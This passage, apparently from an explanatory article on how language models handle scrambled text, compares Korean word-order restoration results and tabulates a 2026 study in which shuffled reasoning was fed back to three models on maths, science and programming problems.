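The average for Korean was 5.7%, little better than picking one of the other 23 orders at random, which would succeed about 4% of the time. Kang and colleagues point out that a Korean syllable carries less meaning than a Chinese character, so it gives fewer clues about where it belongs.

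These failures are weak evidence about entailment. Restoring a fixed expression requires having learned its one conventional order. In a subject-object swap, both orders are good English, and the model has to distinguish their meanings. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to restore a scrambled idiom.

High accuracy on scrambled text is just as easy to misread as low accuracy. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models solve problems with written reasoning. They then shuffled all the words of the reasoning, gave it back to the same model with the problem, and made the model answer immediately. The table shows accuracy in percent.

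| Problems | Reasoning supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Competition maths | Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Competition maths | None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Graduate-level science | Original | 58.1 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | Words shuffled | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Graduate-level science | None | 35.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
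| Programming | Original | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Programming | Words shuffled | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| Programming | None | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, shuffling the words of the reasoning did not lower DeepSeek's accuracy and lowered OLMo's by only 0.3 points. However, the reasoning usually contains the answer, and in one printed example the correct answer, 70, appears several times. When Chen and colleagues hid the answer in GPT-OSS's reasoning without reordering it, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. They also hid the answer in text with shuffled lines, but report no test with both the answer hidden and the words shuffled. The models may therefore have mostly been finding the answer among the shuffled words, which takes little understanding of how the words fit together.

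Programming tasks require the model to write a whole program, so finding one number isn't enough. All three models lost much of their accuracy when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, and OLMo did worse than with no reasoning.
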